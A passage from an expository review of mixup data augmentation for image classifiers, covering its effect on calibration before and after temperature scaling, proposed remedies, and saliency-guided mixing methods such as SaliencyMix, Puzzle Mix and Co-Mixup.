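Zhang and colleagues proved three theorems about this model, all for large datasets. First, if p/n lies between two constants and the clouds aren't too far apart, some Beta distribution of mixing weights gives mixup a lower ECE than ordinary training, with high probability. Second, any fixed Beta distribution raises the ECE when p/n is close enough to zero. Third, when mixing is very weak and the classes are far enough apart, the initial drop in ECE becomes steeper as p/n grows.

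They also proved that if the class centres move from ±θ to ±θ′ after training, a suitable amount of mixing still lowers the ECE as long as (θ′ − θ)·θ is at most p/(2n). Any shift that brings the classes closer together along the original direction meets this condition, and it makes the ordinary classifier even more overconfident.

The theorems explain how mixup could fix overconfidence, but only in a case where temperature scaling, a simpler remedy, also works. With balanced classes, mixup multiplies every weight in this model by the same number. This leaves the decision boundary unchanged and has the same effect as temperature scaling with T = 1.5. A temperature fitted on held-out data would be close to 1/r, the right value in every row of the table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixup may be most useful when training examples are scarce and people don't usually recalibrate afterwards.

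### Wider and deeper networks

To test their theory on neural networks, Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with α = 1. In one series, the networks had eight hidden layers and the width ranged from 10 to 3,000 units per layer. In another, the width was fixed and the number of hidden layers ranged from 1 to 24. Mixup lowered the ECE of the larger networks and sometimes raised that of the smaller ones, as the theorems predict. Cropping and flipping the images didn't change this pattern.

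The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to whether mixup will help, though. In the experiments of Thulasidasan and colleagues, mixup at the same α = 1 made the calibration of an 18-layer residual network considerably worse. The theory might seem to predict a clear benefit for this network, which has about 11 million parameters, or more than 200 for each CIFAR training image. But its ECE on CIFAR-10 was only 0.023 without mixup, which left little overconfidence to correct. A network's overconfidence on held-out images after ordinary training is probably a better guide than its size.

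### Overlapping classes

A single temperature may be inadequate when real examples of different classes look alike. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, consider data with many classes, each overlapping only a few others. In a region shared by two equally common classes, the right prediction is one half for each. A network that fits every training label is often almost certain of one of them, and raising the temperature spreads probability over all the other classes, including those that never occur there. They prove that a modified mixup, which blends many nearby examples at once, keeps the error bounded in such cases.

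The experiments support this less well than the theory does. On two Gaussian classes in 300 dimensions, ordinary training with temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.041 when the classes overlapped little, compared with 0.116 for mixup. When the classes overlapped almost completely, temperature scaling gave 0.469 and mixup gave 0.195. But the temperature-scaled network had an NLL of 4.30 in the second case. A very high temperature would have given each class a probability of one half, for an NLL of 0.69. The fitting procedure seems to have missed a much better temperature, so the comparison is unfair to temperature scaling.

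### Training with unlabelled images

When labels are scarce, researchers often train a first network on the labelled images, use its predictions as "pseudo-labels" for the unlabelled ones, and continue training on both. Zhang and colleagues tried this with an 18-layer network on four image datasets, keeping half of the labels. Pseudo-labels improved calibration on two datasets and worsened it on the other two, but adding mixup in the final stage lowered the ECE on all four. They also proved that some amount of mixing has this effect in the Gaussian model. *CalibrateMix* (2025) points out that random pairing often combines two labels that may both be wrong, because most of the images usually have pseudo-labels. It therefore avoids pairing two pseudo-labelled images or two difficult ones.

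## The case that mixing makes models harder to calibrate

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, also compared the calibration of mixup and ordinary training, using five image datasets and several deep architectures. These are their averages over all the networks, without temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Ordinary, accuracy (%) | Mixup, accuracy (%) | Ordinary, ECE (%) | Mixup, ECE (%) |
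|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.76 | 96.01 | 3.41 | 4.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.21 | 80.04 | 11.57 | 3.71 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.32 | 96.41 | 1.90 | 5.00 |
| Caltech Birds | 78.51 | 79.63 | 2.39 | 14.22 |
| Stanford Cars | 86.74 | 86.67 | 2.06 | 18.13 |

Mixup helped only on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training had left a large calibration error. The bird and car networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and were well calibrated without mixup.

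Maroñas and colleagues argue that calibration requires confidence to match the proportion of each class among similar inputs, so a smooth change in confidence between classes is not enough. Mixup's labels don't take that proportion into account, and they would be correct only if the true probabilities changed linearly between examples.

Their remedy adds to the loss the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy in each batch. With mixup, it cut the ECE to 2.84% on cars and 4.95% on birds, which is still higher than with ordinary training. It cut the ECE to 1.62% on CIFAR-10 and 2.42% on CIFAR-100, which is lower than with ordinary training.

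If an ECE of 18% comes from uniform underconfidence, a temperature below 1 would remove most of it. These results therefore don't show whether mixup does any harm that temperature scaling can't repair.

### Results after temperature scaling

Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether mixup makes networks harder to calibrate in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023). They trained residual networks with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets, with ordinary training and with mixup at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, then fitted a temperature to each network on held-out images. Each reported result is an average of three runs.

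Before temperature scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons. After scaling, it had the higher ECE in 39 and tied in two. Wang and colleagues report that mixup was worse in nearly 82% of cases, but their count also includes the ECE at the best single temperature for the test images.

These are the results at α = 1 for two of the networks:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary, raw ECE (%) | Mixup, raw ECE (%) | Ordinary, scaled ECE (%) | Mixup, scaled ECE (%) |
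|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 18 layers | 2.15 | 14.8 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| SVHN, 110 layers | 2.43 | 13.8 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 3.33 | 12.1 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 3.78 | 10.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 10.9 | 13.0 | 2.56 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 11.9 | 7.50 | 2.64 | 3.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 18 layers | 23.2 | 6.85 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 110 layers | 20.7 | 4.98 | 1.36 | 2.26 |

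For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, scaling reverses the ranking. Mixup has a much lower ECE before scaling and a slightly higher one after. The same reversal happens on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, mixup at this strength is already worse before scaling, which removes most of its disadvantage but rarely all of it.

Many of the remaining differences are a few tenths of a percentage point, which would mean little in a single comparison, and the 48 comparisons share only 16 ordinarily trained baselines. But on SVHN and CIFAR-10, mixup had the higher ECE after scaling in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2025) also found that, with a 101-layer network, mixup had a higher ECE than ordinary training after scaling on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

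CIFAR-100 is the main exception in Wang's data. Weak mixup (α = 0.1) had a lower scaled ECE than training without mixup on all four networks, averaging 1.67% against 2.51%, and its accuracy was two points higher. So mixing doesn't always make a network harder to calibrate, and its strength affects calibration even after scaling.

### What a temperature cannot repair

A single temperature can correct a network's confidence only if the network already gives its safer answers clearly higher confidence than its riskier ones.

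Suppose a two-class test set contains equal numbers of easy and hard images, and a network gets 99% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones right. If its confidence is 0.9999 on the easy images and 0.94 on the hard ones, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.99 and 0.80, which match its accuracies. A second network has the same accuracies but confidences of 0.80 and 0.75. A temperature that raises the first to 0.99 also raises the second to 0.97, and no temperature can bring this network's ECE below about 0.07.

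Wang and colleagues suspect that mixup pushes networks towards the second case because it softens the labels. They use the full version of Carratino and colleagues' formula, which adds a random part to the shrinkage towards the average image x̄ and the average label ȳ:

x̃ = x̄ + λ̄(x₁ − x̄) + εₓ
ỹ = ȳ + λ̄(y₁ − ȳ) + ε_y

Here λ̄ is the average weight of the image with the larger share, which comes first in each pair. The random part depends on the partner and the weight. For the label it is

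ε_y = (λ − λ̄)y₁ + (1 − λ)y₂ − (1 − λ̄)ȳ

and εₓ has the same form. Both average to zero over all partners and weights, so they act as noise around the shrunken example.

At α = 1 with ten balanced classes, the shrunken label of a cat is 0.775 for "cat" and 0.025 for each other class, the same target as label smoothing with a strength of 0.25. If the cat is mixed with a dog at λ = 0.9, the actual label is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", so the noise adds 0.125 to "cat" and 0.075 to "dog" and subtracts 0.025 from each of the other eight classes.

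### Accuracy against calibration

To find out which part of mixup makes models harder to calibrate, Wang and colleagues trained networks with four partial versions of it. One applies only the shrinkage, to both images and labels. Another mixes only the labels. The other two blend the images but keep one-hot labels, either by mixing within a class or by giving the blend the label of one of its two images. The table shows the change from ordinary training, in percentage points, averaged over the four networks.

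| Training method | CIFAR-10, scaled ECE | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, scaled ECE | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, α = 1 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.10 | +3.55 |
| Shrinkage only | +0.91 | −1.01 | +2.24 | −3.92 |
| Only labels mixed | +0.78 | −0.21 | +1.56 | +1.50 |
| Images mixed within a class | −0.11 | +0.08 | −0.69 | −1.12 |
| Images mixed, one-hot label | −0.21 | +0.64 | −0.53 | +0.18 |

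After scaling, both versions with softened labels are worse calibrated than ordinary training, and both versions with one-hot labels are better calibrated. But one-hot labels lose most of mixup's accuracy gain. Wang's group describes this as a dilemma, since the softened labels seem both to improve accuracy and to cause the calibration problem.

The evidence from Tiny-ImageNet is less clear. The two one-hot versions lost 3.0 to 3.7 points of accuracy, and their scaled ECE was lower than mixup's but slightly higher than ordinary training's.

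The shrinkage-only version is also a poor test of soft labels, because it trains on faded images and the test images are not faded. Its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell by 11.5 points, probably more because of that mismatch than because of the labels. Mixing only the labels, which is a cleaner comparison, harmed calibration far more than full mixup did, so blending the images must offset most of the damage. A likely reason is that a blended image shows how much of each class it contains, so the network can learn to be confident when the second image is faint. Unmixed images give no indication of how soft the label will be, so the best response is the same moderate confidence on every training image.

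Thulasidasan and colleagues had found that training on blended inputs with one-hot labels gave worse calibration than full mixup. They measured calibration without temperature scaling, so the two results are compatible. Even without scaling, the ranking depends on the dataset and on α. Using a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, Bouniot and colleagues measured an ECE of 8.09% with one-hot labels and 3.06% with full mixup. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, they measured 1.92% with one-hot labels and 12.30% with full mixup.

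### Mixup in ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which usually improves both accuracy and calibration. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that adding mixup to an ensemble raises accuracy further but makes calibration much worse.

Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers confidence whenever the networks disagree. If one network predicts "cat" with probability 0.9 and another predicts "dog" with 0.7, their average is 0.6 for "cat", while their mean confidence was 0.8. This improves calibration when the networks are overconfident. But networks trained with mixup are often already underconfident, and averaging then widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, because it lowers confidence further while raising the ensemble's accuracy.

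Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. An ensemble represents uncertainty about which model is right, while soft labels represent uncertainty about the data, and most images in these benchmarks have an unambiguous label. They found the same problem with label smoothing, especially at strengths of 0.2 and above. Carratino's formula gives mixup an average smoothing strength of 0.25 at α = 1, the setting they used.

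The experiments used several kinds of ensemble built from a wide 28-layer network. The deep ensemble consisted of four separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble also had four members, but they shared most of their weights, so it needed far fewer computing resources.

| Ensemble and dataset | No mixup, ECE (%) | Mixup, ECE (%) | Class-adjusted mixup, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
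| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 6.15 | 1.92 |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 2.1 | 9.42 | 5.22 |

The last column shows their remedy. After each pass through the training data, the method compares accuracy with confidence for every class on a validation set. If the network is underconfident on a class, the next pass leaves that class's images unmixed; otherwise it applies mixup to them. In one BatchEnsemble run on CIFAR-10, the method applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

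With BatchEnsemble, the remedy keeps nearly all of mixup's accuracy gain. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 81.85% without mixup, 83.12% with it and 83.02% with the remedy. The remedy only partly fixes the calibration of deep ensembles, leaving their ECE more than twice as high as without mixup. On ImageNet, mixup harmed calibration only slightly. BatchEnsemble's ECE there was 2.0% without mixup, 2.1% with it and 1.5% with the remedy.

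Class-adjusted mixup needs labelled validation images, and on CIFAR 2,500 of them came from the training set. Those images could instead be used to fit a temperature, as Rahaman and Thiery proposed at about the same time for underconfident mixup ensembles. Wen and colleagues argue that the two remedies are complementary. Adding temperature scaling to class-adjusted mixup lowered the test ECE further.

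### Undoing the blend during training

If soft labels cause the trouble, one could keep the blended images and find a way to train on one-hot labels without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues do this by blending the same two images twice, with different weights λ₁ and λ₂. If the network responds to blending in a straight line, its outputs f₁ and f₂ are weighted averages of the outputs it would give for the original images, a and b. Two equations with two unknowns then give

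a = [(1 − λ₂)f₁ − (1 − λ₁)f₂] / (λ₁ − λ₂)
b = [λ₁f₂ − λ₂f₁] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

If λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.3, and the network's logits for "cat" are 5 and 0, the recovered logits are 7 for the first image and −3 for the second. The training loss compares these recovered outputs with the original one-hot labels, so nothing penalises high confidence on an unmixed image.

The recovery is accurate only to the extent that the linearity assumption holds, and it magnifies errors more when the weights are closer together. An error in f₁ grows by a factor of 1.4 in the example above, but by 5.5 if the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The best version therefore keeps the difference between the weights above 0.5, and also separates and remixes the features at several hidden layers.

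Compared with ordinary training, this version raised accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 3.4 on CIFAR-100, 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.4 on SVHN. Its scaled ECE was lower by 0.53 points on CIFAR-100 and by about 0.1 or less on the other three. It keeps mixup's accuracy on the CIFAR datasets without the calibration penalty, but it is clearly better calibrated than an ordinary network only on CIFAR-100.

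They also tried the same recovery at test time on networks trained with standard mixup, extending Pang and colleagues' defence. It cut the 110-layer network's scaled ECE on CIFAR-100 from 3.02% to 1.39%, but took 15 rounds of blending per image. An ordinary ensemble did at least as well with the same computation.

### Adding the unmixed images

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, blame a different feature of the method. A network trained with mixup almost never sees a completely unmixed image, so it learns to hedge on everything. Their fix is to add the mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

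loss = ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + η ℓ(f(x̃), ỹ)

The two loss terms have equal weight (η = 1). Training on plain images makes the network confident on real photographs, so the mixed term can use much stronger blending. For standard mixup, a small α is usually most accurate, but with both terms the best α was 10 or 20. At α = 10, about two thirds of the mixing weights fall between 0.39 and 0.61, and the network learns to have low confidence on these heavy blends.

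RegMixup also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a wide 28-layer network reached 81.58% with ordinary training, 82.60% with mixup and 83.25% with RegMixup. RegMixup took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, and mixup took about 1.2 times as long.

Pinto and colleagues measured calibration after temperature scaling as well, using bins that hold equal numbers of predictions:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary (%) | Mixup (%) | RegMixup (%) |
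|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide 28-layer | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 50-layer | 1.45 | 2.17 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, wide 28-layer | 3.84 | 1.98 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 50-layer | 2.94 | 7.47 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet, 50-layer | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.37 |

RegMixup has a lower error than ordinary training in every row. Standard mixup also beats ordinary training in three of the five rows, a much better result than in Wang's experiments. Weaker mixing may partly explain this, since α was 0.3 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.1 on ImageNet. The 7.47% may be a mistake in the paper, because the figure before scaling is also 7.47%.

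Lower confidence on every input also makes unfamiliar images harder to recognise. Pinto and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the spread of the predicted probabilities to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers. The wide network's AUROC was 96.0% with ordinary training, 87.5% with mixup and 96.7% with RegMixup. Mixup did worse than ordinary training in 11 of 12 such tests, which contradicts Thulasidasan and colleagues' finding on STL-10 but agrees with what Yun and colleagues found.

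### Mixing similar images more strongly

Bouniot and colleagues trace the problem to mixing pairs of images that are far apart. A blend of two distant examples is more likely to fit neither of their labels, and the researchers prove a lower bound on the chance of a wrong label that grows with the distance between the two classes. When they trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixing only pairs closer than the median distance gave better calibration than mixing only pairs farther apart. But restricting the pairs too severely reduced accuracy, so their method keeps every pair and adjusts how strongly it blends them.

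For each pair, the method draws the mixing weight from Beta(τ, τ), where

τ = τ_max · exp(−(d − 1) / (2s²))

Here d is the squared distance between the two images' hidden features, divided by the average for the batch. The usual settings are τ_max = 1 and s = 0.25. A pair at the average distance gets τ = 1, so every mixing weight is equally likely. If d is 0.8, τ is about 5 and most blends are fairly even, while a d of 1.2 gives a τ of 0.2 and most blends are close to one of the two images.

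Their experiments also retest the earlier remedies on a 101-layer network, with each method's official code and settings:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, raw / scaled ECE (%) | CIFAR-100, raw / scaled ECE (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, raw / scaled ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.30 / 0.58 | 14.33 / 1.82 | 4.03 / 1.62 |
| Mixup | 2.20 / 1.47 | 5.77 / 2.58 | 5.49 / 1.93 |
| Undoing the blend (Wang and colleagues) | 2.30 / 0.93 | 9.55 / 2.39 | 7.86 / 1.52 |
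| RegMixup | 1.64 / 1.27 | 6.72 / 2.66 | 10.19 / 0.84 |
| Similarity-based mixing | 2.20 / 0.47 | 2.23 / 1.11 | 3.04 / 1.06 |

Similarity-based mixing is the only method here with a lower scaled ECE than ordinary training on all three datasets. It also raised accuracy on all three, from 74.27% to 78.20% on CIFAR-100. RegMixup was the most accurate, at 78.85%.

The other two remedies perform worse here than in their own papers. After scaling, both are worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and better only on Tiny-ImageNet. Bouniot's group was proposing a rival method, and it tuned that method by cross-validation while taking its competitors' settings from their authors. Even so, the disagreement suggests that gains of half a point in scaled ECE may not carry over from one network to another.

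The methods also differ in training time. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 17 seconds with mixup, 28 with similarity-based mixing, 32 with RegMixup and 46 with Wang's method.

### Learning how soft the labels should be

AutoLabel, from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, treats the softness of a label as something to measure. It sorts altered images into groups by how much the alteration has changed them, and keeps a separate label confidence for each group. After every pass through the training data, it alters a set of held-out images in the same way and updates the confidence:

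new confidence = old confidence − step × ECE × sign(average confidence − accuracy)

The training labels become softer if the network is overconfident on that group and harder if it is underconfident. With a step of 0.02 and an ECE of 0.05, the label changes by 0.001 per pass. The confidence can't fall below the network's accuracy on the group, and the remaining probability is split equally among the other classes.

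Qin and colleagues mainly tested AutoLabel on methods that alter one image at a time and normally keep its one-hot label. One of these, AugMix, blends an image with distorted copies of itself. On CIFAR-100, AutoLabel lowered the ECE of a wide network trained with AugMix from 4.5% to 1.8%, while ordinary label smoothing lowered it to 2.6%. On ImageNet, the ECE fell only from 1.5% to 1.4%. They report that AutoLabel also improved calibration when combined with mixup. These results support the view that a fixed rule for softening labels is unlikely to suit every image. However, AutoLabel needs held-out data throughout training, which on CIFAR meant setting aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images.

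### Before or after rescaling

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring calibration at different stages. Thulasidasan and colleagues compared networks directly after training, while Wang and colleagues treat training and temperature scaling as one system and measure calibration only after both steps.

Wang's approach makes more sense when labelled held-out images are available. Fitting a temperature is quick and leaves accuracy unchanged, so there is little reason to accept a network's raw confidence. In 47 of Wang's 48 comparisons, an ordinary network with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than a mixup network without it. Getting the best raw calibration from mixup also requires held-out data, because the best α varied between datasets, and anyone with enough data to choose α can also fit a temperature.

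Judging raw confidence makes the most sense when labels are so scarce that every example has to go into training, or when nobody will recalibrate the model before using it. Weak mixing is then a reasonable default. Mixup lowered the raw ECE in 14 of Wang's 16 comparisons at α = 0.1, but in only seven at α = 1, where it made raw calibration several times worse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Training methods may also have an advantage over recalibration when the test images differ from the held-out ones.

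Even by Wang's standard, mixup's accuracy gain can outweigh its harm to calibration. On CIFAR-100 at α = 1, mixup raised average accuracy by 3.55 points and average scaled ECE by only 0.10 points, a trade most users would accept. On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, the same setting lowered average accuracy and made scaled calibration worse.

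## The case for choosing what to mix with saliency maps

CutMix weights the two labels by the area each image occupies, even when the pasted patch shows only background. Uddin and colleagues argue that this teaches the network false features. Convolutional networks are very sensitive to texture, so a network trained on many patches of carpet labelled "cat" may learn to associate carpet with cats. The patch can also cover the main object in the other image, such as a dog's head, leaving mostly grass in an image still labelled largely "dog".

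Saliency-guided methods try to avoid both problems, so that each mixed image contains useful evidence about both classes.

### How to make a saliency map

One common method uses the gradients of the classifier itself. It runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the image's label, and works backwards to find how much the loss changes with each pixel. The saliency of pixel i is the length of the gradient across the colour channels c:

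sᵢ = √(Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂xᵢ,c)²)

If a pixel's gradients for red, green and blue are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, its saliency is 0.5. Computing the saliency takes an extra forward and backward pass for every batch, which roughly doubles the computation.

Computing a class activation map takes only a forward pass. The map is a sum of the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each weighted by how strongly it counts towards a given class. The map is coarse because that layer has a low resolution.

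Model-free detectors don't use the classifier. The spectral residual method, for instance, computes an image's frequency spectrum, subtracts a smoothed version of it, and converts the remainder back into a map in which unusual regions are bright. It is fast, but it doesn't use the label and can highlight a striking background instead of the object.

Vision transformers produce a saliency map as a by-product. They divide an image into patches and add a "class token", a set of features from which the network makes its prediction. At each layer the class token takes an average over the patches, weighted by attention, and the weights show which patches contribute most. A method that uses the weights from the ordinary training step needs no extra pass through the network.

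Kang and Kim (2023), in *GuidedMixup*, tested the same mixing method with two kinds of saliency map. On a dataset of bird species, with an 18-layer network and batches of 16 images, spectral residual maps added 8% to the training time and gave 71.95% accuracy. Gradient maps added 89% and gave 74.47%. Gradient maps also gave higher accuracy on every other dataset where Kang and Kim compared the two on clean images with the same 18-layer design.

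### Cutting around the most salient pixel

SaliencyMix, by Uddin and colleagues, changes one step of CutMix, the choice of patch. It computes a saliency map of the source image, which supplies the patch, and finds the pixel with the highest value. It centres a patch of random size on that pixel, shifting the patch if it would cross the edge of the image. It pastes the patch at the same position in the target image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image takes up in the result. Uddin and colleagues compared four saliency detectors and got the lowest error with a model-free one designed for finding people in a scene.

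Uddin and colleagues also compared different places to cut and paste patches, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Patches from around the least salient pixel gave a much higher error than patches from around the most salient one, which supports the premise that the patch's content matters. Pasting worked best at the same position in the target, rather than in the target's least salient region, where the patch would be least likely to hide the object. They suggest that sometimes hiding the object helps because it makes the network learn other features. If so, a method that always keeps both objects visible loses some of that benefit.

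Their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over five runs, depend heavily on whether training also used random cropping and flipping:

| Network | CutMix, no cropping or flipping, error (%) | SaliencyMix, no cropping or flipping, error (%) | CutMix, with both, error (%) | SaliencyMix, with both, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer | 34.42 | 28.73 | 19.42 | 19.29 |
| 50-layer | 31.65 | 24.89 | 18.72 | 18.57 |
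| Wide 28-layer | 23.21 | 19.45 | 16.66 | 16.56 |

Without cropping and flipping, SaliencyMix lowers the error by 4 to 7 points. With them, which is how most people train, it lowers the error by at most 0.15 points, less than the usual variation between runs. On ImageNet, the error fell from 21.40% to 21.26% with a 50-layer network, a difference of 70 of the 50,000 validation images, and from 20.17% to 20.09% with a 101-layer network.

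Estimates of how much training time SaliencyMix adds differ widely. Uddin and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in 0.83 hours with ordinary training, 0.89 with CutMix and 0.91 with SaliencyMix. Kang and Kim found that SaliencyMix added 353% to the training time on bird photographs with batches of 16, and 923% with batches of 64. They had turned off parallel processing during augmentation, and their photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10's 32×32-pixel images. The saliency detector probably adds little time when spare processors can prepare small images in advance, and much more otherwise.

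### Choosing a mask and moving the pieces

SaliencyMix's rule doesn't prevent a patch from covering the most salient part of the other image. For example, two images might each have four cells, with saliencies of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the mixed image might take two cells from each. A patch with the second image's first two cells satisfies the rule because it contains that image's most salient cell. The mixed image then keeps 0.8 of the second image's saliency but only 0.2 of the first's, a total of 1.0 out of 2.

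The best mask takes the first and third cells from the first image and the other two from the second. It keeps 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, barely more, because both objects are in the same cell and only one can stay there. If we first swap the second image's first and fourth cells, its most salient part moves to the fourth cell, and the mixed image keeps 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

Puzzle Mix does both things. It chooses a mask and then rearranges the pieces of each image beneath it:

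x̃ = z ⊙ Π₁ᵀx₁ + (1 − z) ⊙ Π₂ᵀx₂

The mask z gives each cell a value of 0, ½ or 1, the share taken from the first image. Π₁ and Π₂ specify where each cell of the two images moves. The label weight λ is the average of z. Kim and colleagues choose the mask and the moves to minimise

F = −K + βU + γV − ηP + ξT

where s₁ and s₂ are the saliency maps, each scaled to add up to 1, and

- K = Σᵢ [zᵢ(Π₁ᵀs₁)ᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)(Π₂ᵀs₂)ᵢ] is the saliency that remains visible, 1.6 in the example.
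- U = Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)², summed over neighbouring cells, penalises a mask that switches often between the images. This matters because saliency maps are noisy.
- V adds up the differences in pixel values where neighbouring cells meet, so it favours seams where the two images look alike.
- P = Σᵢ log p(zᵢ) keeps the mixture near the λ drawn for the batch. For the values 0, ½ and 1, the probabilities p are (1 − λ)², 2λ(1 − λ) and λ². At λ = 0.5, a half-blend is twice as likely as either pure choice.
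- T is the total distance that the cells move, which keeps objects from being scattered across the image.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, β = 1.2, γ = 0.5, η = 0.2 and ξ = 0.8. In the four-cell example, the swap gains 0.5 in saliency and moves two cells. With ξ = 0.8, it is worthwhile only if the cells are less than about 0.31 apart in the units of T.

Trying every mask would take far too long, since even a 4×4 grid with three values per cell has 43 million. Puzzle Mix uses graph cuts instead. With only the values 0 and 1, one can draw a network of links with a node for each cell and one for each image. The strength of each link is the cost of separating the nodes it joins. The cheapest set of links that disconnects the two images then divides the cells between them. This finds the best mask exactly if neighbouring cells cost no more when they agree than when they disagree:

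e(0, 0) + e(1, 1) ≤ e(0, 1) + e(1, 0)

Kim and colleagues prove that this holds when γ is no larger than β. When mask cells can take three values, the algorithm repeatedly picks two of the values and uses a graph cut to redivide the cells that have those values between them. It stops when no such exchange lowers the cost, so the resulting mask may not be the best possible one.

With the mask fixed, choosing the moves is an optimal transport problem, which means finding the rearrangement with the lowest total cost. The cost of moving cell i to position j is ξ times the distance, minus the cell's saliency if that position is visible. The exact algorithm is slow for fine grids, so Kim and colleagues use an approximate one. It assigns each cell to its lowest-cost position. Where cells conflict, it keeps the lowest-cost assignment and reassigns the others. For 1,024 cells, the approximate algorithm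 was 8.6 times faster than the exact one. Ten pairs of training runs showed no detectable difference in accuracy between the two.

Kim and colleagues checked whether Puzzle Mix's labels fit its images better by giving mixed images to an ordinary 18-layer classifier. The classifier's two most probable classes matched the two true classes more often for Puzzle Mix than for mixup or CutMix, and its loss on the mixed labels was lower. This is good evidence that both objects remain recognisable, but it doesn't show that training on such images is more useful.

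On CIFAR-100 with a wide 28-layer network, the error was 17.50% for CutMix and 15.95% for Puzzle Mix. Since the saliency maps require a second forward and backward pass, Kim and colleagues also trained Puzzle Mix for half as long to equalise the number of passes. The error was then 16.23%, so most of the gain remained. On ImageNet with a 50-layer network, the error was 22.92% for CutMix and 22.49% for Puzzle Mix after 100 epochs, and 21.40% and 21.24% after 300.

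The ablation on the wide network complicates the explanation, because the advantage over CutMix seems to depend on combining saliency with some of the blending that mixup does. Removing the moves raised the error only from 15.95% to 16.38%, but removing half-blended cells raised it to 17.39%, almost the same as CutMix. Without those cells the method only cuts and pastes, and it was hardly better than using random rectangles, even though the full algorithm still chose and rearranged the salient regions.

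Part of the largest reported gain may have nothing to do with saliency. Puzzle Mix cut the error of an 18-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet from 43.33% to 36.52%, but it also trained on the unmixed images by adding their loss to the mixed one. This requires no extra computation because the saliency calculation already produces the necessary gradients. Kim and colleagues say the addition improves accuracy, and they describe it only for their own method. On ImageNet, the 100-pass run used it for the first 40 passes, while the 300-pass run, which had a smaller gain, did not use it. Pinto and co-workers later found that adding an unmixed loss to plain mixup also raised accuracy.

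### Mixing a whole batch at once

Puzzle Mix has to work with whatever pair it receives. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Mixup*, choose the combinations as well. Their method takes a batch of images and produces a batch of mixed ones, each of which can contain parts of two, three or more originals. For cell k of mixed image j, a list of weights zⱼₖ gives the share of each original, and the weights add up to 1. The method minimises

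F = Σⱼ Σₖ cₖ·zⱼₖ + β Σⱼ Σ (1 − zⱼₖ·zⱼₗ) + γ max{τ, Σⱼ Σ_{i≠j} oᵢᵀA oⱼ} − η Σⱼ Σₖ log p(zⱼₖ)

In the first term, cₖ lists the negated saliency of each original at cell k, so including salient cells lowers the objective. The second term lowers it when neighbouring cells k and l come from the same original. The last term controls the proportions, much as in Puzzle Mix.

The third term provides diversity. Without it, every mixed image would be the same, because the same combination would minimize the other terms each time. The list oⱼ counts how many cells mixed image j takes from each original. Suppose there are three originals and 16 cells, and A is the identity matrix. Two mixed images that both take eight cells from the first original and eight from the second have counts of (8, 8, 0) and an overlap of 8×8 + 8×8 = 128. If one of them instead has counts of (0, 8, 8), the overlap drops to 64.

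The full matrix A also slightly penalizes putting originals in different mixed images when their most salient points are far apart. This makes the method more likely to combine them, since their objects can appear together without being moved. The threshold τ stops the penalty from pushing overlap below a set level. Kim and colleagues found that without this limit, many outputs were unmixed originals.

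The algorithm updates one mixed image at a time while holding the others fixed, using the same kind of graph cut as Puzzle Mix. It works on a 4×4 grid and splits a batch of 100 into groups of 20 to save time.

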